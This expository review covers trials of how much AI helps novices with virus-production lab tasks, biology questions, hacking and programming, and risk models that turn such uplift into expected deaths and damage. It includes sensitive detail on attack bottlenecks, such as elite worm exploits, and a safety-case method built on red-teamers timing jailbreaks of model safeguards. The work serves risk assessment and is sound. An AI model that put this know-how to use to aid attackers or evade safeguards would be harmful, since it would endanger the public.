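Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. To avoid making anything dangerous, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

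An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but, like the other main funders, had no authority over its design.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

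| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring genetic material | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was statistically significant.

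The researchers then fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). It gives a 78% chance that AI helped with the core sequence at all. The model uses far more data than the nine completions, but it assumes that AI has broadly similar effects on different tasks. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a preregistered one.

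People with AI also tended to get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the stage. An attacker with a year instead of eight weeks might turn such a lead into a finished product, though the trial can't show whether that would happen. If it did, the completion rates would understate the uplift.

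The participants' use of AI suggests why it did not help more. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video demonstrates a manual skill better than text does. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

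### What the trial could detect

"No significant difference" can mean that AI had no effect or that the trial was too small to find one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on the number of successes as well as the number of people, and nine successes are very few.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. With the baseline at 6.6%, AI would have had to more than triple completion, to roughly 22%, for an 80% chance of detection with the exact test they used, or to about 20% with a less strict test. The researchers put the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would nearly double completion to about 12%, at 36%.

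Larger trials would help, but the required sample size rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, researchers would need about 280 people per group, and to detect a 1.4-fold increase, more than 1,300.

The result is more informative about large effects. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters predicted the result before the trial ended. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the sequence. In the internet group, 6.6% of 76 people did, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%, which is compatible with the forecast. The interval for the AI group was about 2% to 13%, so the forecast for that group was much too high. This is one of the few direct comparisons between expert judgement and measurement for a quantity that a risk model needs. A model that used the forecasts would have multiplied the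 baseline by 2.25 at these steps.

### Why the ratio per task cannot be multiplied

The trial estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 on a typical task but by only 1.32 on the three core tasks together, and the number of people who finished those three was no higher with AI. Multiplying the typical-task estimate across the three tasks would give 2.7. An analyst whose risk model multiplies step probabilities might apply that estimate to all five tasks, which would give 1.4⁵, or 5.4 times the baseline.

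The most basic mistake is to assume that 1.4, an average, applies to every task. About 78% of the internet group passed the first task, and multiplying that by 1.4 would give the AI group an impossible pass rate of 109%.

The two ratios also overlap. Participants could attempt to produce the virus only after they had grown cells, and the researchers calculated each success rate from everyone in the group, including people who never reached the task. Help with growing cells therefore also raises the success rate for the virus task, so multiplying the two ratios counts that help twice.

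Finally, people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, so multiplying the ratios for separate tasks can overstate the effect of AI on passing all of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 people pass each of two tasks without AI, and 30 of 100 do with AI, a ratio of 1.5 for each task. If the people who pass one task are the same people who pass the other, the number who pass both rises from 20 to 30, which is also a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two tasks' ratios would give 2.25.

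The formula's conditional probabilities avoid this double counting, but a trial's conditional rates can mislead if AI changes who reaches the later tasks. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 40 of those without AI pass the first task, and 20 of those 40 pass the second. With AI, which helps only on the first task, 20 more people pass it, all of them weaker, and two of these pass the second. The success rate on the second task is then 50% without AI and 37% (22 of 60) with it, because more weaker people attempt it. Multiplying the rates within each group still gives the right totals, 20% and 22%. But an analyst who treats the lower rate as AI's effect on the second task, and uses it in another scenario, will be wrong.

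Using one ratio for all the steps that a trial covers is safer than multiplying ratios for separate steps. For the core sequence, this means using 1.32 with its full interval. Multiplying the typical task's interval across five tasks would instead give a range from 0.2 to more than 120.

### Novices answering biology questions on a computer

A second trial used many of the same AI models and found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with the internet alone. Another 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience did longer design and coding tasks, each in only one condition.

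Novices with AI were reported to be 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5. The table gives average scores for four of the task sets.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
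| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

On the first two sets, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet, at 22.2% and 31.0%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the difference may partly reflect the time available.

The design problem was the exception, with no gain from AI. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, which left little for the AI to find. That would suggest that AI helped with the other tasks mainly by finding and explaining information. But the researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions for the design problem, and some models refused to answer, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence for any explanation.

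The trial has other weaknesses. Most of the question-and-answer results depend on ten people, some participants had experience testing language models, and the alternation between conditions was not random. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in scores.

The two trials probably disagree because one measured written answers and the other measured laboratory work. An AI model can write the answer to a biology question, and the participant only has to pass it on. On many of the task sets, the models alone scored higher than novices using them, so the novices may sometimes have made the answers worse. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the answer into careful manual work and notice when something has gone wrong. If those skills are the bottleneck, AI could more than triple a novice's score on written questions and still barely raise the completion rate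 in the laboratory.

AISI's results also suggest that AI helps a great deal with written work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which draws on UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write feasible laboratory protocols for recreating a virus. AISI also says its internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is more worrying than the result of Hong and colleagues. But showing that some novices can succeed with help doesn't show how many more succeed because of it.

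A risk model with separate steps for planning and laboratory work can use both kinds of result. The ratio of about 3.5 is some evidence about planning, and the ratio of 1.32 is some evidence about laboratory work. Averaging them would be a mistake, and so would using the written result for the whole attack just because it is more precise.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the models' usual safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. An analyst would therefore have little reason to lower the estimate for planning much because of the safeguards on mid-2025 models.

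### Trials by AI developers

AI companies have run uplift trials since at least 2024, most of them small. The table draws on the comparison that Gupta and colleagues compiled.

| Company and year | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 (laboratory) | 8 | No evidence of uplift |
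| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude 4 models) | 8 to 10 per condition | 2.53 times (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Amazon, 2026 | 527 | Material uplift in one of four fields |

With 8 to 10 people in a condition, one or two unusually able participants can change the ratio considerably, and Anthropic reported its 2025 figures without a significance test. Zhang and colleagues say that notable uplift in these trials still contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4. Relying on such figures can be reasonable for a precaution, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, but a risk model uses the ratio itself and so needs an uncertainty interval around it.

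Amazon's trial was much larger. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios, and experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. One group used the model from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the range of a grading scale. They found material uplift only in the radiological field, and the least concern in the biological field.

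AI did not greatly improve written biological plans in this study, which complicates the contrast between written and laboratory work. The experts judged whole plans for feasibility, while Zhang and colleagues scored answers to set questions. Amazon's participants also had less time, and the models may have differed in ability.

Two features of the design make the result hard to use in a risk model. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the four extra hours of work. Gupta and colleagues also required uplift in both revised and new plans, but the radiological gain they describe was in plans written from scratch.

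The larger problem is that nobody carried out the plans, so experts had to estimate the chance that each would work, and their estimates differed widely. For biological plans written or revised with AI, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and specialists in terrorist operations put it at almost 20%. A trial that uses such estimates as its outcome still depends on expert judgement, but the experts grade specific plans without knowing who had AI, which is easier than forecasting the effect of a benchmark score. Amazon's graders also judged each stage on the assumption that all earlier ones had succeeded, which gives their estimates the conditional form that the risk formula requires.

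In response to this result, Amazon added training data and filters aimed at the radiological weakness, retested the model, and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Comparing other developers with Amazon is hard, partly because of poor reporting. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found that no developer's model report met a full set of standards for describing chemical and biological evaluations.

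### Trials of hacking

The main trial in cybersecurity is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, half of whom RAND assigned to use AI tools. They attempted challenges that involved operating in networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

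RAND later summarised the uplift as statistically insignificant. Participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. As in the laboratory trial, the low success rate makes the result less informative, because a test that nearly everyone fails cannot reveal a modest benefit. The result is still evidence that the AI of 2025 did not let novices carry out difficult attacks reliably.

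By June 2026 RAND had come to a different view of current systems after comparing AI agents with human performance. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. The two studies differ in method as well as date, since the first measured people who used AI for help and the second measured what agents could do. An attacker can now hand the work to an agent, so an analyst should not use the first study's result as the uplift from a 2026 agent.

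Much of the other evidence is weaker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one researcher with an engineering background but no hacking experience, who solved four of five contest challenges with the help of an AI agent framework. The study compares her with contest teams, but not with a similar novice working without AI. It shows that such a novice can succeed at these tasks, but not how often novices do or how much the AI contributed.

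### What happened when programmers used AI

Trials in ordinary work have also found less benefit from AI than one might expect from benchmark scores. In early 2025, when AI systems were already doing well on programming benchmarks, the research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

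The gap between the believed and measured effects of AI is a reason for caution in any risk model that relies on what users say. In a 2026 METR survey, workers' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier result. Risk models should treat hackers' boasts about AI with at least as much caution as these survey answers.

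Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with better AI tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

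The people and tasks that benefited most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Paying participants $50 an hour instead of $150 may have made this worse. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI sped up work by 5% to 25% depending on the context. It assumes high values for the missing data to test how much they could matter, so it is better evidence of how large the bias could be than of the true speedup.

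Uplift studies of attacks could face the same difficulty. Researchers can still find people who will attempt laboratory work without AI, but fewer people will have learned to solve problems without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop people from holding back tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

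### Where trials cannot go

The laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of paid participants' time, most of it spent on attempts that failed. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate for the core sequence would require about 17 times as many people. Researchers could instead test an easier part of the attack or measure partial progress, but then someone would have to judge how the result relates to complete success.

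Trial results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the last session, when newer models were already available. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, make the same point about their pilot, in which five people worked with AI and five without. They recommend using large trials to develop benchmarks that researchers can run on each new system. This would combine the realism of a trial with the speed of a benchmark, provided that the relationship between benchmark scores and trial results stays the same as AI improves.

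Participants differ from attackers in ways that are hard to correct for. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most studies to use college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI. They add that groups matter as well as individuals. Hong and colleagues did not let participants ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home, but a real group could do both and give each job to its most able member. Trials report an average effect, but a group that selects its members may depend on the few people who gain most from AI. Attackers must also obtain materials and equipment unnoticed, a step the laboratory trial left out.

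Researchers cannot ethically let participants complete an attack, though they can use harmless substitutes or stop at a written plan. Every trial therefore omits some of the steps that lead to harm, and the bottleneck may be one of them.

Controlled trials still cannot reproduce state-level attacks, as Murray and colleagues noted. Researchers could test security professionals on single tasks, but a state operation may involve large teams, secret tools and months of preparation. For those scenarios, a risk model has to use simulated attacks, records of past operations and expert judgement.

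## From measured uplift to expected harm

A trial can show that AI makes people more likely to succeed at a task, but a regulator wants to know how many deaths or how much damage would follow. Four studies have used a hypothetical test result to estimate deaths, damage in dollars or the probability of a disaster. The researchers had to combine that result with statistics, historical records and a great deal of judgement, and the test result affects the final estimate much more in some studies than in others.

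### Ten percentage points in the laboratory

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much two hypothetical effects of AI would raise the chance of an epidemic. The first, which a future trial might find, is a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The second is that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet in a 2023 study.

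He considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His formula has six factors:

Expected annual deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus in a good laboratory could also make it secretly and release it. Intent is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month on an attempt in a given year. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. In the table, an arrow marks a value that he changes in the AI scenario, and the last row is the product of the other four.

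| Quantity | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

The three groups together would carry out about 0.008 attacks a year at baseline and 0.057 with AI. Righetti puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at 20%, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. His Monte Carlo simulation gives 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%).

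He estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The simulation gives 2,000 deaths a year at baseline (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI (1,200 to 305,000). Using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life, he values the extra 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion a year.

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths rather than 2,000. The headline figures are medians of the simulated results, but expected harm is the mean, which is higher here. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed distribution in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve), the intervals imply means of about 8,000 deaths at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. A regulator comparing the estimate with a legal limit on expected harm should use the mean.

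### Where the numbers come from

None of the baseline values comes from a trial, since Righetti found no public study of how well novices perform in a laboratory. The table lists his evidence for each factor. The last column shows the ratio of the top to the bottom of his 90% interval for STEM graduates, a measure of his uncertainty.

| Factor | Main evidence | Top of interval divided by bottom |
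|---|---|---|
| People | Statistics on degrees and wealth | 4 |
| Laboratory success | Expert forecasts, error rates in other technical work | 40 |
| Operational success | Records of terrorist plots, expert forecasts | 7 |
| Intent | A few past cases, rates of other violence | 100 |
| Chance of an epidemic | Interviews and an earlier risk assessment | 4 |
| Deaths per epidemic | Natural epidemics since 1600 | 100 |

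Intent is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti judged that about two known attackers in 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, which implies roughly 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. Publicly known plots against American presidents suggest 0.1 per million, and some forecasters gave figures as high as 100. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

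Data on deaths are plentiful, but they come from natural epidemics, and the average depends on a few extreme events. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

Operational success illustrates the point about conditional probabilities. Righetti's sources suggest a success rate of about 20% for novices in general, but a novice who has already made a virus is probably unusually capable. He therefore raises the figure to 50% in his text, but his tables use 26%. Using 50% for both of the less expert groups would raise the annual probability in the AI scenario from 1.1% to 2.0%.

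### How much of the increase the trial explains

A trial of the kind Righetti describes would measure only one of the changes in his AI scenario, the rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. That change alone would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from his judgement that AI good enough to help graduates would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed.

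Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, reasoning that the AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the people it has newly enabled to make a virus. The scores for attack plans therefore don't enter the calculation as a number.

He also puts the trial's ten-percentage-point gain directly into the formula, which is questionable given his own evidence. He estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. If AI helped only those who lasted three months, a ten-point gain among trial participants would become a gain of about three points among attackers, though those who continued longer might gain more. In his survey, forecasters attributed 85% of graduates' successes without AI to people who work for at least six months, so a short trial would miss most of those successes.

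The trial of mid-2025 models described earlier probably rules out an effect of this size for those models on the tasks it covered. The difference in completion rates had a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. But the participants had only eight weeks and were not trying to produce influenza.

Splitting attackers into groups also means that the number of actors and their intent no longer cancel out of the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, because the ratio depends on each group's share of the risk without AI. In Righetti's baseline, PhDs account for about three-quarters of attacks because he judges them ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates, so helping only the graduates triples the risk. If he had judged the two groups equally likely to try, the same trial result would have raised the risk eightfold.

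The damage figures matter more in a second scenario, where AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The annual probability increases only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but annual deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. Most of the increase in deaths comes from Righetti's decision to raise the assumed deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. He defines the capability by whether a panel of experts would consider a proposed virus likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19, so the test result would also depend on expert judgement.

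Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and of deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates may support the model less strongly than they appear to, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures and may have anchored on them. The reviewers also disagreed enough that some of their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

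### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) applies a similar approach to malware that spreads by itself and destroys or encrypts data. It identifies one main bottleneck, which is developing an "elite exploit". An elite exploit attacks widely used software, takes control of a machine remotely, and spreads without anyone clicking on anything.

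There is unusually good historical evidence for this bottleneck. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms on record. Evidently, attackers who had lacked the exploits could carry out the rest of the attack once they had them. There is also evidence of intent, because individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder.

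The damage is far less predictable. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on the leaked exploits, but Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers had tried to confine the harm to Ukraine. With modest changes to the code, either attack might have cost around $100 billion. No test of an AI system's ability to write exploits could distinguish between these outcomes, which depend on how far the worm spreads, what it does to infected machines, and how quickly someone stops it.

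If AI raised the annual chance of a major worm from 5% to 15%, expected harm would increase by $100 million a year for a worm like WannaCry, $1 billion for one like NotPetya, and $10 billion for the worst case. The estimate of expected harm would therefore span a hundredfold range even if evaluators measured the change in probability perfectly.

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort, and that anyone could download the AI, which had no safeguards. Under the risk model, expected damage from the first major worm would grow by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the total directly, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled.

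Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as guides to the order of magnitude. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster agreed on the overall size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. The critic of SaferAI's method raised the reverse problem, in which experts agree on every step but not on the total. The disagreement in the survey is almost as worrying, because two people who reach the same total for incompatible reasons will react differently when a test changes one of the parts.

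The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic developed after the survey was designed. They do not think AI has met the threshold, since nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they say it is hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

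### Forecasting the effect of a benchmark result

Experts can also estimate the overall effect of a test result directly, without estimating each step in the chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected such estimates for biology in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

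The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that would change under 13 hypothetical results for AI. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. The baseline isn't directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15%, which covers only lone wolves but counts much smaller epidemics.

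Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test OpenAI's o3 model, and found that it already matched a top team in April 2025. Most participants had misjudged the part of the problem that is easiest to check, which is a reason for caution about their estimates of the parts that are harder to check.

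A later survey by the same institute gives a reason to doubt that the risk had already risen fivefold, as the study implied if read literally. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists several months after o3 had matched the virologists on the benchmark. The participants' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Some may not have known about that result. The participants in the first study, who expected such a score only after 2030, may also have imagined an AI that was much more capable in other ways. If so, a score that arrives years early without those other abilities is weaker evidence of risk than they had assumed.

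A laboratory trial is closer to the real task, and forecasters adjusted their risk estimates in response to one. Parry and colleagues told them that AI had not significantly helped novices in the eight-week trial. Of the 65 who then answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median risk would rise to 0.7%. If 50% completed them, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success to roughly double the overall risk. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than proportionally, because the outcome includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and AI help for novices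 changes neither. The forecast also broadly agrees with Righetti's model, in which an elevenfold gain for STEM graduates alone triples the risk.

This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Righetti co-wrote the July 2025 study, used its forecasts as evidence for several of his factors, and recruited superforecasters who had taken part in it.

### Safeguards as lost time

All these estimates depend on whether attackers can use the AI's abilities. Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required AI companies to keep their models closed and guard against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), and required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove almost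 90% of the increase in risk from AI. But the 0.4% covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from safeguards on the AI itself.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to measure that contribution. They assume that safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time, so that some attackers give up before they succeed. Their formula for annual risk is

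risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage per success. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. To find the uplift, an analyst calculates the risk with the success curve for attackers who have the AI and face its safeguards, then subtracts the risk calculated with the curve for attackers without the AI.

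To obtain the second curve, the developer pays testers to get round the safeguards and records how much time they need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. This delay shifts the curve for an unprotected AI:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker who makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day would need *r/Q* days with an unprotected AI. With safeguards, the same requests take an extra *E(r)* days. For example, 60 requests at two a day take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds another 30, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success as in 30 days with an unprotected AI.

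The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that safeguards double the time an attacker needs, and that an attacker with one month and an unprotected AI would succeed 2% of the time.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
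| 8 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 8% | 3.7% |

With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, expected annual harm is $8 million without AI, $80 million with unprotected AI and $37 million with safeguards. The safeguards remove about 60% of the uplift. That percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage per success, so a developer needs to know them only to show that the remaining $29 million of uplift is below a fixed limit.

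The result also depends on how persistent attackers are, which experts have to judge. If 60% of attackers were willing to spend eight months and only 10% gave up after two months, the uplift remaining with safeguards would rise from 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Righetti's estimates of persistence could inform this judgment, though they rely on a small number of terrorist cases.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false. They assume that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed, whereas Righetti expects more people to try once AI makes success more likely. They also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They suggest making each assumption cautious enough that the model overstates the risk, but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. The testers must be at least as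 skilled and motivated as the attackers they represent, or the developer will overestimate the delay.

A measured delay can also disappear suddenly if someone publishes a method that completely defeats the safeguards. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to pass the developer's limit after such an event, because novices need months to complete an attempt. They argue that a developer who can respond within one month would have enough time. This argument does not apply to attacks that take only a few days.

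For models that anyone can download, the delay may be close to zero. In the worm survey, the median respondent expected closed models with safeguards to carry less risk than open release, but respondents disagreed about how much less. They thought safeguards would mainly hinder less skilled attackers and that more sophisticated ones could probably get around them. An analyst who assigns the same delay to every group of attackers would therefore overstate the protection against the most dangerous groups.

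### How much uncertainty better evaluations could remove

The four studies leave different amounts of the answer to judgement.

| Study | What tests could supply | What history supplies | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Laboratory success, part of operational success | Number of people, deaths in natural epidemics | Intent, chance of an epidemic |
| Halstead and Righetti | Share of hackers who can develop the exploit | Damage from past worms | Willingness to attack, spread and damage of a new worm |
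| Williams and colleagues | Whether AI has reached the stated score | Background for the forecasts | Risk before and after |
| Clymer and colleagues | Success with AI, time lost to safeguards | Background for the expert estimates | Attempts, persistence, damage, success without AI |

Righetti published enough intermediate results to estimate roughly what better tests could achieve. In his AI scenario, the top of the 90% interval is 24 times the bottom for the number of people able to carry out an attack, 85 times for the annual probability of an epidemic, and 254 times for annual deaths. The interval widens when he adds intent and the chance of an epidemic, and again when he adds the death toll.

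If these factors are independent and roughly lognormal, the uncertainty accumulates in proportion to the squared logarithms of the three ratios, and those squares are 10, 20 and 31. About a third of the uncertainty in annual deaths therefore comes from the number of capable people, a third from intent and the chance of an epidemic, and slightly more than a third from the death toll. Perfect evaluations of laboratory and operational success would remove less than a third, because the number of capable people also depends on how many people are in each group. Even if they removed the whole third, the interval would run from roughly 2,000 to 190,000 deaths a year.

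The reviewers' answers suggest that evaluations would help even less. Their baseline ranges covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for deaths. By the same calculation, the number of capable people accounts for only about a ninth of the uncertainty.

The published summary of the worm study gives too little detail for a similar figure, but the hundredfold spread in damage between WannaCry and the worst case would remain however well evaluators measured exploit development. Clymer and colleagues' model benefits most from testing, provided that the developer wants to know what fraction of the uplift its safeguards remove. An estimate of the absolute risk would still include all of the uncertainty about attempts and damage.

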